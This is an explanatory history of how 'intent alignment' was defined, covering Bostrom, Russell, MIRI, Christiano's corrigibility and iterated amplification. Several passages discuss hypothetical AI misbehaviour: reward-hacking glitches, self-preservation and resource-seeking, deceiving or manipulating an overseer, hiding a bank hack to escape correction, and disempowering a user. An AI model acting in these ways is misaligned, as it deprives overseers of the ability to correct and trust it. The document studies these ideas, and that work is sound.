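# Intent alignment: how a narrow definition of the AI alignment problem arose, spread and changed

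## What "control" and "alignment" meant before 2018

Intent alignment is the property that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. The operator is the person or group whose wishes the system should serve. Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, proposed this as the meaning of "aligned" in April 2018. The definition does not require the system to be competent enough to succeed, or the operator to want the right things. It therefore differs from value alignment, the property that an AI's goals match human values. Writers on value alignment disagree about whose values they mean and how far to idealize them.

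Before 2018, researchers mostly called this family of problems "control" or "alignment", and they used neither word consistently. Most of their definitions were based on a picture of an advanced AI as a machine that pursues a goal somebody has written down for it.

### Reward and utility

In machine learning, programmers use an algorithm to adjust the numbers inside a model until its behavior scores well on some measure, rather than writing out the rules it follows. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the system learns by acting. Its actions result in a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that it takes actions leading to high reward more often.

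The reward is only a measurable stand-in for what the programmers want. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a system that learns to play video games from the score. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it will exploit the glitch and neglect the game its programmers had in mind. A more capable learner finds more glitches, so added capability can make the result worse. The example shows more about the behavior such training favors than about what goes on inside the system. A policy can collect a lot of reward in training without *trying* to collect it, just as most people do not try to have as many children as possible even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

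The expected-utility maximizer is an older and more abstract figure, from decision theory. It has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. For each action open to it, it estimates how probable the various outcomes are, and it takes the action with the highest average utility. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, illustrated this with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia* in a talk, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Mickey Mouse wants the broom to fill a cauldron, so he writes a function that gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The expected utility of an action *a* is then simply the probability that the cauldron ends up full:

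$$E[U \mid a] = 1 \cdot P(\text{full} \mid a) + 0 \cdot P(\text{empty} \mid a) = P(\text{full} \mid a)$$

Suppose the broom could stop now and be 99% sure of a full cauldron, or keep pouring and be 99.9% sure. It keeps pouring, and the workshop floods. One fault is that the function omits everything else Mickey cares about, as Soares says in the Future of Life Institute's text of the same talk. Another is that the broom maximizes the probability of a full cauldron. A slightly higher probability is always better, so the broom never reaches a point where it has done enough.

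### Bostrom's control problem

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if a machine like this became far more intelligent than its makers. He used the term "control problem" for the question of how the makers could still keep it from harming them. He borrowed his terms from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises whenever one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests may differ.

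Bostrom found two such problems in an AI project. The sponsors depend on developers who might build the system to suit themselves, and the project as a whole depends on a machine that may have goals of its own. Vetting, contracts and supervision are familiar remedies for the first problem. Bostrom thought the second needed new methods, because a very intelligent system could behave well for as long as it was weak and under observation. He sorted the candidate methods into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by sealing it inside an isolated computer ("boxing"). Motivation selection shapes its goals.

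Christiano adopted Bostrom's word "control" and called his blog "AI control". He found the second principal-agent problem the most useful part of Bostrom's scheme.

### Where "alignment" came from

Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter used the phrase "value alignment" in a conference paper as early as 2002, but few people cited it. The phrase caught on after 14 November 2014, when Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, published a short comment online. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that people should worry about a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, rather than about spooky machine consciousness. He saw two difficulties. The utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help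 with almost any task.

Russell also gave a mathematical reason why small omissions matter. When a system optimizes over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values. If people care about one of those, such as the water level on the workshop floor, the solution may be terrible. Russell wanted the field to pursue intelligence "provably aligned with human values" instead of pure intelligence, and he called the task of getting there the value alignment problem.

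In slides for a later talk, Russell proposed that machines learn human values through inverse reinforcement learning instead of having people write the values down. A machine watches someone act and infers the value function that would best explain the behavior. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that the owner values coffee, but does not come to want coffee itself. Russell set this up as a game between a human who knows the value function and a robot that tries to maximize it without knowing it. He did not have a universal moral code in mind. Years later, according to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he told the magazine that nobody he knew in the field believed in a single set of human values to put into the machine. In 2016, the Future of Life Institute reported that Russell had received over $5.5 million for a new research center in Berkeley, with value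 alignment, his phrase, among its main objectives.

MIRI adopted the word at almost the same time. In their 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals "aligned with human interests", or "aligned" for short. Two years later Taylor and colleagues, also at MIRI, asked how to make a system's behavior "aligned with the interests of the operators". This narrowed the aim considerably, from the interests of humans in general to those of the operators, though they did not comment on the change. They divided the work into value specification (writing better objectives) and error tolerance (designing systems that avoid large side effects even when the objective is somewhat wrong).

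Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave the widest definition in *AI alignment* (2015), an article for the online encyclopedia Arbital. There the term covers the whole research topic of developing advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". Yudkowsky deliberately left "good" open, as a placeholder for ideas still under debate. He treated Russell's value alignment problem as the primary subproblem of this larger field.

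Yudkowsky also disliked the other names. "Control problem" sounded adversarial to him, as if a rocket were already pointing the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. "AI safety", he thought, suggested an extra that engineers could add afterwards, whereas nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. Arbital's *AI alignment* heading therefore covers topics from the design of objectives to arms races between AI developers, including the much-debated question of how fast an AI might gain in capability.

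The differences between these definitions are easiest to see in a single case. Taylor and colleagues imagined a team that asks an advanced system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. Suppose a hospital hires a firm to run such a system, and several things go wrong.

The system proposes to cover the land with robotic laboratories, which would find a cure quickly but wreck the biosphere, because its objective mentions only the cure. This is a failure under every definition. Next, the firm quietly steers the search toward a drug that it owns. This is Bostrom's first principal-agent problem, not his second. It also falls outside the 2016 operator wording if the firm counts as the operator, since the firm gets what it wants. It would still be a failure under a literal reading of Russell's phrase, "the values of the human race". Then the engineers grow suspicious and lock the system in an isolated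 computer. Bostrom's control problem covers this measure, but value alignment does not, because the lock does not change the machine's preferences.

Two further problems fall most clearly under Arbital's heading. The system might simulate patients in such detail that the simulations can suffer, which Arbital lists as "mindcrime". Nobody at the hospital or the firm has considered this possibility, and a definition that refers to the operators covers it only if they would object on reflection. A rival firm might also be rushing to release a more powerful system, so the hospital needs to know how quickly such systems improve. A word this broad can name a field, but people can no longer tell from it which problem a given researcher is trying to solve.

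### The case for prosaic AI

Christiano wanted a problem he could start working on, and on 19 November 2016 he published an argument for studying the alignment of what he called prosaic AI. This meant artificial general intelligence (AGI) built by scaling up known machine-learning methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. An AGI would be able to reproduce the full range of human behavior.

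He began by claiming that nobody would know how to align such a system. It would most likely learn by reinforcement, which optimizes a concrete reward that a computer can easily calculate. No one had a way to make it carry out human wishes instead.

Christiano's example was an autonomous organization, a company run by software that learns to maximize profit. With very powerful learning algorithms, it might outcompete human firms at making and selling cheap goods, but it might also get better at influencing government policy and at extortion. The shareholders could capture the profits as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward signal, and ordinary law could restrain the organization as long as it was too weak to defy the law. Christiano expected both conditions to fail as AI improved. The shareholders would then own an organization that did not represent their interests, and the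 world would be full of similar organizations that nobody could govern.

People could respond by agreeing to keep powerful systems under tight limits. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might overtake the cautious majority. Five days earlier, in *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) had conceded that solving AI control might only delay the need for global coordination, but had still thought the problem worth solving. He thought humanity would probably get through a period of voluntary restraint, but the remaining risk was still far more than he was willing to accept.

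Christiano argued for working on alignment before AGI exists because researchers would learn little by waiting. If AGI arrives without new ideas about intelligence, they will learn which known approach works and many engineering details, and experiments may make alignment research several times more efficient. But these gains will not show researchers how to proceed if they had no idea before. An approach that works regardless of the details would already be a large advance. Even if the right approach depended entirely on an unknown detail, Christiano calculated that knowing it in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the likeliest possibility. For example, with four equally likely designs, a researcher who studies one has a one in four chance of having chosen correctly, so early work loses at most a factor of four. Arbital's *Scalable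 AI control* similarly recommends looking now for techniques that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable.

This is the part of the argument most open to doubt. A system that involves no new theory of intelligence can still surprise its builders by what it learns and how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and such surprises could matter a great deal for aligning it.

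Christiano put the chance of building prosaic AGI above 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done well against methods that depend on understanding thought. He thought a forecaster in 1990 could already have given the same cluster of possibilities a 10–20% chance. He also argued that work on aligning prosaic AGI would keep much of its value if AGI were built another way, since that AGI would probably use many of the same techniques. Prosaic AGI was also most likely if AGI came soon, and he guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times as much in that case.

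As of October 2026, the odds that known methods will lead to AGI look much better than one in ten, because the most capable systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data and then by reinforcement learning, without any new theory of intelligence. Researchers still dispute whether these methods will be enough.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, objected that aligning prosaic AI is probably infeasible, and that a safe design requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that showing a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, and that no existing argument came near that standard. He also argued that if the problem is infeasible, people need to know, because alignment research could not catch up after such systems exist and only coordination between developers could prevent a catastrophe. Strong evidence of infeasibility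 might also persuade AI researchers to take a different path. The first reply is a good reason not to be confident in the MIRI view. But research may not produce the evidence that the second reply relies on, since years of failed attempts could leave people with neither a solution nor a convincing demonstration that none exists.

### Christiano's vocabulary in 2016

On the same day, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (Christiano, 2016) ordered the competing terms from general to specific. AI safety covered all the problems that AI poses, especially powerful AI. AI control was the narrower task of making sure that systems try to do the right thing and do not competently pursue the wrong one. Value alignment, the narrowest term, meant understanding how to build systems that share human preferences, including finding out what those preferences are. In Yudkowsky's scheme, by contrast,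 "alignment" was the widest term.

Christiano's own usage varied. *AI alignment topics*, his undated call for research proposals, applied "AI alignment" to building systems that "robustly advance human interests", which is much closer to Arbital's usage. In 2017, after an email discussion with others who used these words, he began to say "alignment" for roughly what he had been calling "control". "Control" has since acquired a different meaning. The textbook of the French AI safety center CeSIA uses it for ways of restraining a system that acts against human interests, such as monitoring or a kill switch, which is close to the capability control in Bostrom's original problem.

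## Iterated amplification and the need for an AI that tries to help

Christiano settled on the word "alignment" while he was developing a training method, and the method explains much of what he wanted the word to mean. He wanted to train AI systems on work that their trainers cannot judge, such as making economic policy or securing a large computer network. In his proposal, iterated amplification, a human helped by copies of the current model supervises the next model, round after round. The last model is safe only if every round preserves some good property of the model before it. Christiano therefore needed a property that a weak early model could already have and a very capable later one could keep.

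### From the steering problem to corrigibility

Christiano's *The Steering Problem*, a document from 2014 that he abridged and published in November 2018, assumes that machines can already predict, plan and learn as well as a person. Christiano asks whether a programmer could use these abilities to write a program "as useful as a well-motivated human". His example is an AI that has to run an academic conference. Writing down exactly what makes a conference good would take impractically long. An AI that copies successful organizers can never do better than they do. An AI that maximizes satisfaction scores will produce a conference designed to score well on the survey, and a thorough survey is expensive. People usually solve this problem by giving the job to someone who cares how it turns out.

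Christiano called this person Hugh. A program passes his test if it can take Hugh's place in any project without the project needing many more resources. The test does not require anyone to define a good conference, or the program to be wiser than Hugh. Christiano noted that even with enough computing power to run any algorithm in a single step, it is not clear how to write the program.

In December 2014 he proposed a more concrete design, the approval-directed agent. An AI called Arthur considers each action open to it, estimates how highly Hugh would rate that action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating:

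$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; E[\text{rating}_{\text{Hugh}}(a)]$$

Unlike Mickey's broom, which ranked outcomes, Arthur ranks actions by how highly Hugh would rate them, so it needs no goal of its own and no theory of which futures are good. Christiano expected this design to fail less severely. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly too, but Hugh can notice and correct it, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake.

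Hugh still has to choose his ratings carefully, so that a deadly mistake rates far below a short delay. Suppose Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives.

A larger problem is that Arthur acts only on what looks good to Hugh, so in chess it plays the moves Hugh likes, even if it could find better ones. And if Arthur searches through enough possible actions, it may find one whose description alone manipulates Hugh into approving. Both problems call for an overseer smarter than the process that proposes the actions, and iterated amplification is a way to build one.

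In 2015 Christiano applied the same modesty to machines that learn what people want. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious learner works out a person's preferences about the very long term, so that if humanity disappeared tomorrow, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. A narrow learner works out more immediate preferences, such as that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. It does not replace these with very different short-term goals, even if it thinks those would serve the user's deeper values better.

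The obvious objection is that helping with appointments will not be enough once machines can make much better long-term plans than people. Christiano replied that "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" and "acquiring resources" are also short-term goals that people have. A narrow learner could pursue these goals as capably as it can and leave the big questions to its users. It would still have to understand what "meaningful control" is, which is difficult, but much less so than understanding human values completely.

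In 2016 Christiano called an agent "benign" if it optimizes in accordance with its users' preferences, though such an agent can still be mistaken about what they are. By 10 June 2017, when he published *Corrigibility*, he had decided that he should have been arguing for corrigibility instead. Other researchers had mostly discussed corrigibility in connection with narrow behaviors such as respecting an off switch, but Christiano used the word as broadly as he could. In his sense, a corrigible AI helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes. It keeps them informed, helps them clarify their preferences, and leaves them in effective control of their resources, but it does not have to share their values exactly.

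He thought an AI that cares about its overseer's short-term preferences would get this property without a special mechanism. It would switch off when the overseer pressed the off button, because that is what the overseer wants. He contrasted this with Russell's game, in which a robot infers a human's values and then acts on them. If the robot gets them slightly wrong and pursues them over the long term, a human who tries to correct it becomes an obstacle.

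### One question through two rounds

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described the training scheme in detail. It repeats two operations. In amplification, a human *H* answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model *A*. *H* decides which subquestions to ask, the copies answer them, and *H* puts the answers together. In distillation, a training algorithm teaches a new model to give the team's answers on its own. Each round therefore looks like this:

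$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\left(\text{Amplify}^H(A_n)\right)$$

One of their test problems, for example, can be pictured as eight numbered lockers, each containing a slip of paper with the number of the locker to go to next. Locker 1 sends you to 4, locker 4 to 2, locker 2 to 7, and locker 7 to 3. The task is to find where you are four steps after starting at locker 1. *H* can open one locker at a time, and knows that four steps are the same as two steps taken twice.

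In the first round, the model *A*₀ answers at random. If *H* gets the four-step question and asks *A*₀ which locker is two steps from locker 1, the reply is useless. But *H* can answer the two-step question alone, by opening locker 1 and then locker 4 and reading the number 2. After training on many questions like this, with many arrangements of lockers, the new model *A*₁ can answer two-step and three-step questions directly.

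In the second round, *H* gets the four-step question again. One copy of *A*₁ reports that two steps from locker 1 lead to locker 2, and another reports that two steps from locker 2 lead to locker 3. *H* correctly answers "3". The next model, *A*₂, trains only on the question and the final answer. It learns to answer four-step questions in one go, possibly by a method quite unlike *H*'s. After a third round the model can answer eight-step questions, and after five rounds it can handle any number of steps up to 63.

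Mistakes accumulate from one model to the next. If *A*₁ is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, *H* will be right about 98% of the time on four-step questions, because both subanswers have to be correct. If every later model were exactly as accurate as its teacher, accuracy on 32-step questions would be about 85%. Early models therefore need to be very reliable on easy questions before anyone uses them to help train later ones.

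Iterated amplification is similar to the method behind AlphaZero, a program that became extremely strong at chess and Go. AlphaZero's search through possible moves plays better than its neural network alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. AlphaZero also has an outside standard, because the rules of the game determine who won, whereas iterated amplification is intended for questions where no such standard is available.

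One such question is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Waiting to see how they perform would take a decade, so *H* can instead ask copies of *A* to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. Each copy's question can be split further, for example into what similar projects exist and what they cost. *H* then has to decide how much weight to give each answer, which takes value judgments as well as facts. The next model has to learn these judgments while it learns about transit.

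Iterated amplification works only if *H* and several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues argued that this is a modest assumption, because even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn from. They also thought a team of copies would be easier to run than a human organization, because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it is given, so there are no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage. But training a model to solve a problem does not guarantee that solving it is the model's only goal, so this advantage over human organizations exists only if the copies are already trying to help.

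### What each round must preserve

The argument that the scheme is safe takes the form of a proof by induction. *H* is trying to do what *H* wants. If the copies of *A* are trying to help *H*, then *H* and the copies together are also trying to do what *H* wants. If distillation produces a new model with the same aim, the next round can start from that model. Christiano expected *H*'s part to become very small by the end of training, when copies of the model would do nearly all the overseeing. The aim then has to carry over from one model to the next with little help from *H*.

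If the property were instead "*A* has the correct utility function", somebody would have to say what the correct function is, and Christiano doubted that there was an answer. People give inconsistent replies when asked how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he thought it unlikely that a single notion of "what I want" underlies them. He did not know how to define such a function even with unlimited computing power. *H* would therefore have nothing to compare *A*₁ with after the first round. *A*₁ is also too simple for the question to make much sense, since it can follow lockers for two or three steps but has no opinion on population ethics that could be correct or incorrect.

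"*A* tries to help *H*" avoids these problems because it refers to a person who is there in every round and can answer questions. A weak model can have this property while knowing very little about what *H* cares about, and a later model can keep it while learning more. The research program therefore needed to define alignment in terms of trying, because a definition that also required success would exclude every early model and the induction could never start.

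The property is still hard to define and verify. *H* sees only the model's answers, and a model that is trying to help can give the same answers as one that is trying to look helpful. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano called "benign" a slippery concept and described his own argument as "still not quite right and not at all formal". So the induction hypothesis can be stated, but nobody has a test that shows whether it is true of a given model.

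### The basin of attraction

Christiano argued that an AI that is corrigible enough will tend to become more corrigible. He therefore did not think corrigibility had to survive each round perfectly.

Most agents would rather create successors that share their own preferences, so an AI with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally pass the distortion on. A corrigible AI prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows these only approximately, it knows the overseer would want it to understand them better. A range of imperfect starting points, which Christiano called a basin of attraction, should therefore lead toward the same place. He compared such an AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, in contrast to the usual picture of someone on a balance beam with a fatal drop on either side.

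Christiano used this idea to answer the worry that, as amplification makes teams of copies more capable, their values may gradually drift away from *H*'s. He argued that a team will keep trying to notice and correct any drift too small to destroy its corrigibility, so researchers could concentrate on preventing the large failures that would push a system out of the basin. He conceded that some changes that look small would also do this, and that corrigibility learned from examples could break down in situations unlike those in training.

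Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubted in 2018 that a system could safely learn to be corrigible. Several items on Christiano's list, such as helping people clarify their preferences, seemed to him to require near-human skill at understanding a user and noticing ambiguity. In one version of amplification, each human overseer sees only a small piece of the problem, and Dai was unsure how much a system built from such restricted overseers could learn about people. He argued that until the system had learned enough, it would be either dangerous or not generally useful.

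Christiano replied that he had meant an AI that helps to the best of its abilities, with no minimum level of skill. He also thought that understanding the user was only one of many factors in how dangerous an assistant is. In his view, an AI does not need much insight to see that an irreversible agreement is a big decision and that it should consult its user first.

The first part of this reply settles whether a clumsy assistant can count as corrigible, but not whether it will move further into the basin. To do that, the assistant has to recognize which changes its overseer would regard as improvements, and Dai thought it might lack this skill.

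Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that corrigibility might have a simple core. But Yudkowsky objected that an AI could behave well while it was less intelligent than people, then reach extreme conclusions from the same simple principle once it could think about it more deeply. Christiano answered that corrigibility would be part of how a corrigible AI reasons, not a principle it reasons about. This was a claim about what training would produce inside a model, and neither man had evidence about it.

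They also disagreed about how easily a machine could learn what an overseer would object to. Yudkowsky thought this seemed easy only to humans. Christiano argued that recognizing whether a plan misleads someone is much easier than inventing the plan, so any system clever enough to deceive people could also predict that they would object. He is probably right that it could predict this, but it would avoid an action only if the predicted objection counted against that action when it chose what to do. His argument therefore helps only if the AI is already approval-directed or close to it.

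In a 2018 critique of amplification, Yudkowsky added that a team may not inherit the good intentions of its members. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. If the man orders food this way, his own taste has no influence on the order. Similarly, a huge team of copies might understand and plan things that no single copy understands, and the good intentions of each copy might have no influence on the plan. This objection applies to the amplification step of the induction. *H* would have trouble checking that step because each *H* sees only a few subquestions and their answers.

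Dai asked Christiano whether they could settle any of this without building such an AI. Christiano hoped that experiments would show how complex tasks break into simpler pieces, and whether breaking them up could introduce goals that *H* would not approve of.

### The 2018 experiment

In October 2018, Christiano and colleagues published an experiment that addressed the narrower question of whether a model can learn a difficult task from its own amplified answers, without being given the correct ones. The training signal changes as the model changes, so the process might have been unstable or very slow.

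They used five computational puzzles and replaced the human with a short program that splits each question into easier ones. To avoid calling this program too often, they trained a second model to imitate it. The second model worked with copies of *A* to produce most of the training data. The puzzles began at size 8 and grew whenever *A* reached 85% accuracy, up to size 64.

| Task | What the model has to find | Calls to the splitting program |
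|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where a chain of up to 63 steps ends (the locker problem) | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

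For comparison, they trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning, with the correct answer to every question. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, but it took about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own training answers. They wanted amplification to come close to supervised learning but had not expected it to do better, since the method is for cases in which nobody has the correct answers.

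Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification used at most 24,000 calls to the splitting program. This is encouraging for tasks where human time is expensive, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because each call gave the system a step from a known method of solving the puzzle, which is worth more than a single answer. The system also received correct replies to the most basic questions, such as what is in a given locker.

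Christiano and colleagues were open about how much they had simplified. The experiment does not show whether people can split up interesting real problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when they do. All five puzzles have answers that a computer can check, although the method is meant for questions without such answers. They also expected to train the model by reinforcement in realistic cases, with a reward learned from the amplified team, but they did not try this here. The training questions already included the subquestions the system would need, whereas a designer working on a real problem would have to put that set together.

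The experiment also does not test the safety argument, because a model that follows lockers has no operator to deceive and nothing to gain from a wrong answer. The results support the claim that ability can grow from round to round, but they provide no evidence that good intentions survive the process, which Dai and Yudkowsky doubted.

### After the experiment

Within two years, other proposals were using iterated amplification, including many of those in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). In the simplest version, a model learns to imitate a human who has access to that same model. Hubinger combined this with separate oversight, in which the human and the current model also examine the model in training. This oversight makes sense if imitating a well-meaning team might not be enough to make a model well-meaning.

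Christiano later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and by the time of his interview with Filan (2021) he was at the Alignment Research Center, working on ways to align future machine learning systems with human interests. He came to think it was usually better to work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it knows. He regarded this as close to the core of corrigibility, since "honestly tell me what's going on" is much of what an overseer wants from a corrigible AI. ELK is also a more definite problem, because researchers can describe a case in which a model knows that someone has tampered with a camera and ask what training would make it report the tampering.

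Research on corrigibility continued. In 2024 Max Harms proposed making it an AI's only goal, because other goals give an AI reasons to resist correction. He kept the idea of a basin of attraction, but rejected Christiano's view that corrigibility would emerge from training a system to satisfy people's short-term preferences. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed, and that there were no benchmarks or training runs to test his proposal.

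A later essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that the basin would not protect against the most dangerous mistakes. Its main analogy is a shipbuilder who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. Repeated testing will find leaks, but it will not show whether the ship can survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For that, the builder needs a theory of how storms and age affect ships.

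The essay claims that AI developers have no such theory. They can correct every fault they see in a new system and still not know how it will behave after it has run ten large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. The AI may be willing to help, but it too would be guessing about what it will become. Training against visible faults can make matters worse by hiding a fault without removing its cause.

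This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument, which assumes that either the overseer or the AI can tell which direction leads further into the basin. The essay's conclusion that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail" has weaker support. It relies on imagining many faults that could pass every available test and then judging how likely they are, which the essay says is hard to do without bias. The essay also says that better tools for looking inside models would improve the odds, but argues that the benefit would run out quickly once developers had fixed the visible problems.

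## The April 2018 definition

On 7 April 2018, Christiano put the property that amplification has to preserve into one sentence. The sentence opens a short blog post, *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). When he calls an AI *A* aligned with an operator *H*, he means:

> *A* is trying to do what *H* wants it to do.

Christiano defined the alignment problem as building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators, and warned that this was "significantly narrower" than some other definitions. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, and doesn't cover working out what the right thing is. An aligned AI would try to work that out too, but like a person it might get the answer wrong.

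### The well-meaning assistant

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what *H* wants. Anyone who builds an AI with the same relationship to *H* has solved the alignment problem in his sense, even if the AI often makes mistakes.

He listed four kinds of mistake that such an assistant can make. Suppose *H* asks it to clear an overgrown garden. The assistant may misunderstand the instruction and pull out wildflowers that *H* planted on purpose. It may know too little about the world, and use a weedkiller without realizing that the poison will run into a neighbor's pond. It may know too little about *H*, and light a bonfire that it expects to fill the street with smoke, without realizing that *H* would mind. Or it may build a second AI to do the gardening, and try but fail to make that AI aligned.

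The last mistake could be much worse than the others, because the second AI is not trying to help *H* and may be hard to stop. So on Christiano's account, an aligned AI can still cause a disaster.

He used "aligned" only to describe the assistant's motives. An assistant that learns everything about *H* becomes a better assistant, but no more aligned. He added that the word stops making sense for very weak systems, such as one that cannot recognize *H* or communicate with *H*. This is awkward for iterated amplification, because the earliest copies of the model may be too simple for the word to apply.

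### Apples and oranges

The sentence "*A* is trying to do what *H* wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de dicto* ("about what is said") and *de re* ("about the thing"). On the de dicto reading, *A*'s aim is itself "do whatever *H* wants". On the de re reading, *H* wants some particular thing, and *A* aims at that thing.

In Christiano's example, *A* thinks *H* likes apples, so *A* goes to the store to buy some, but *H* prefers oranges. The de re reading is false, since *H* wants oranges and *A* is trying to get apples. The de dicto reading is true, because *A* is buying the apples to do what *H* wants. Christiano meant the de dicto reading, so he counts *A* as aligned.

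Suppose instead that the store pays *A* a commission on oranges, and *A* buys oranges for that reason. *A* is then aiming at what *H* wants, so the de re reading is true. But *A* would have bought oranges whatever *H* preferred, so *A* is not aligned in Christiano's sense. On his reading, an assistant can make honest mistakes and still be aligned, but its aim must depend on what *H* wants. An aligned assistant that buys apples by mistake will go back and exchange them once it learns that *H* wants oranges.

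It will also try to do what *H* wants when it decides whether to ask. Christiano thought this should depend on how important the choice is to *H*, how confident *A* is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. In the simplest case, if *A* has a probability *p* of being wrong, a mistake would cost *H* an amount *L*, and an interruption would cost *c*, then *A* should ask when

$$p \cdot L > c$$

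If *A* has a 10% chance of buying the wrong fruit, it should ask only if the wrong fruit is more than ten times as bad as the interruption. *A* can also get this calculation wrong and still be aligned. For example, it might overestimate how much *H* hates interruptions and so not ask when it should.

### What the definition leaves out

This version of the alignment problem no longer includes making an AI better at predicting the world or at guessing what its operator would like. It includes correcting an AI's moral and psychological errors only where that is part of getting the AI to try to do what *H* wants. Christiano called this a critical difference from some other common definitions.

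He also left out confinement, such as boxing. He described alignment as a particular approach to Bostrom's control problem, one that prevents the AI's preferences from differing from its operator's in the first place. He thought there was a tentative consensus in favor of this approach.

The definition leaves open the hard question of what "what *H* wants" means, in a form that could guide a machine's behavior. Answering it is different from finding out what *H* wants on a given occasion. *H*'s preference for oranges is an ordinary fact, and an aligned AI can be wrong about it. But if *H* craves a cigarette while trying to quit smoking, an AI cannot determine what *H* wants just by collecting more facts, because the answer depends on whether cravings count as wants. Christiano wrote that without more clarity about this question, people will not be able to build an AI that tries to do what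 *H* wants.

He drew the line there because he thought the excluded problems were much less urgent and would probably take totally different techniques to solve. In the online discussion that led to the post, he used physics as an example. If "alignment" covered all research that helps AI turn out well, it would include studying dangerous high-energy experiments so that a well-meaning AI does not destroy the world by accident. Such research might be valuable, but it has little to do with shaping an AI's motives.

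The point about techniques is convincing for physics but less so for understanding people. In iterated amplification, a model has to learn from the same answers by *H* both to help *H* and to recognize what *H* would object to, so researchers probably could not work on the two separately. The point about urgency depends on how much damage a well-meaning but ignorant AI would do, the question on which Christiano and his critics disagreed most.

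### "Trying" and "wants"

Christiano called his definition "extremely imprecise". He expected it to correspond to a more exact concept, but thought this might not become clear until researchers had made significant progress on the problem.

It is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI. Christiano rejected the simple answer that a trained system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded.

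A case that Dai raised in the discussion shows how much depends on the word. Dai asks an AI to make him some money, and it hacks into his bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano did not consider this incorrigible, but he would have if the AI had hidden the hack because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it. The two cases would look the same to an outside observer, since they differ only in why the AI covered its tracks.

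He considered "what *H* wants" even more problematic than "trying", and his remarks in the discussion suggest two different readings of it. He first described an aligned AI as one that tries to do what you want and, especially, is not trying to take your resources or disempower you. Later he imagined an AI that effectively pursues its user's long-term values and would probably disempower the user in the short term, to expand faster and keep the user safer. He called this AI "aligned" but not "corrigible". The two remarks are consistent only if "what you want" means immediate wishes in the first and long-term values in the second.

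Corrigibility was no better defined. Three days after Christiano's post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong published *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). In a comment on the essay, Christiano agreed that if there was a useful concept here, nobody had defined it precisely. There was also no training method that he believed would produce corrigibility.

### How "control" became "alignment"

Christiano stopped using the word "control" after an email thread in 2017. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who objected to the word, started the thread with about a dozen people who often used the term "AI alignment". This account of the thread comes mainly from Christiano himself, who first gave it about a year later.

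By that account, Bensinger suggested using "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem, since most people already used it more or less that way. He later clarified that he meant only Bostrom's second principal-agent problem, the one between people and their AI. Christiano had meant the same thing by "control". He had no strong feelings about the word, so he went along with the others and renamed his blog to match.

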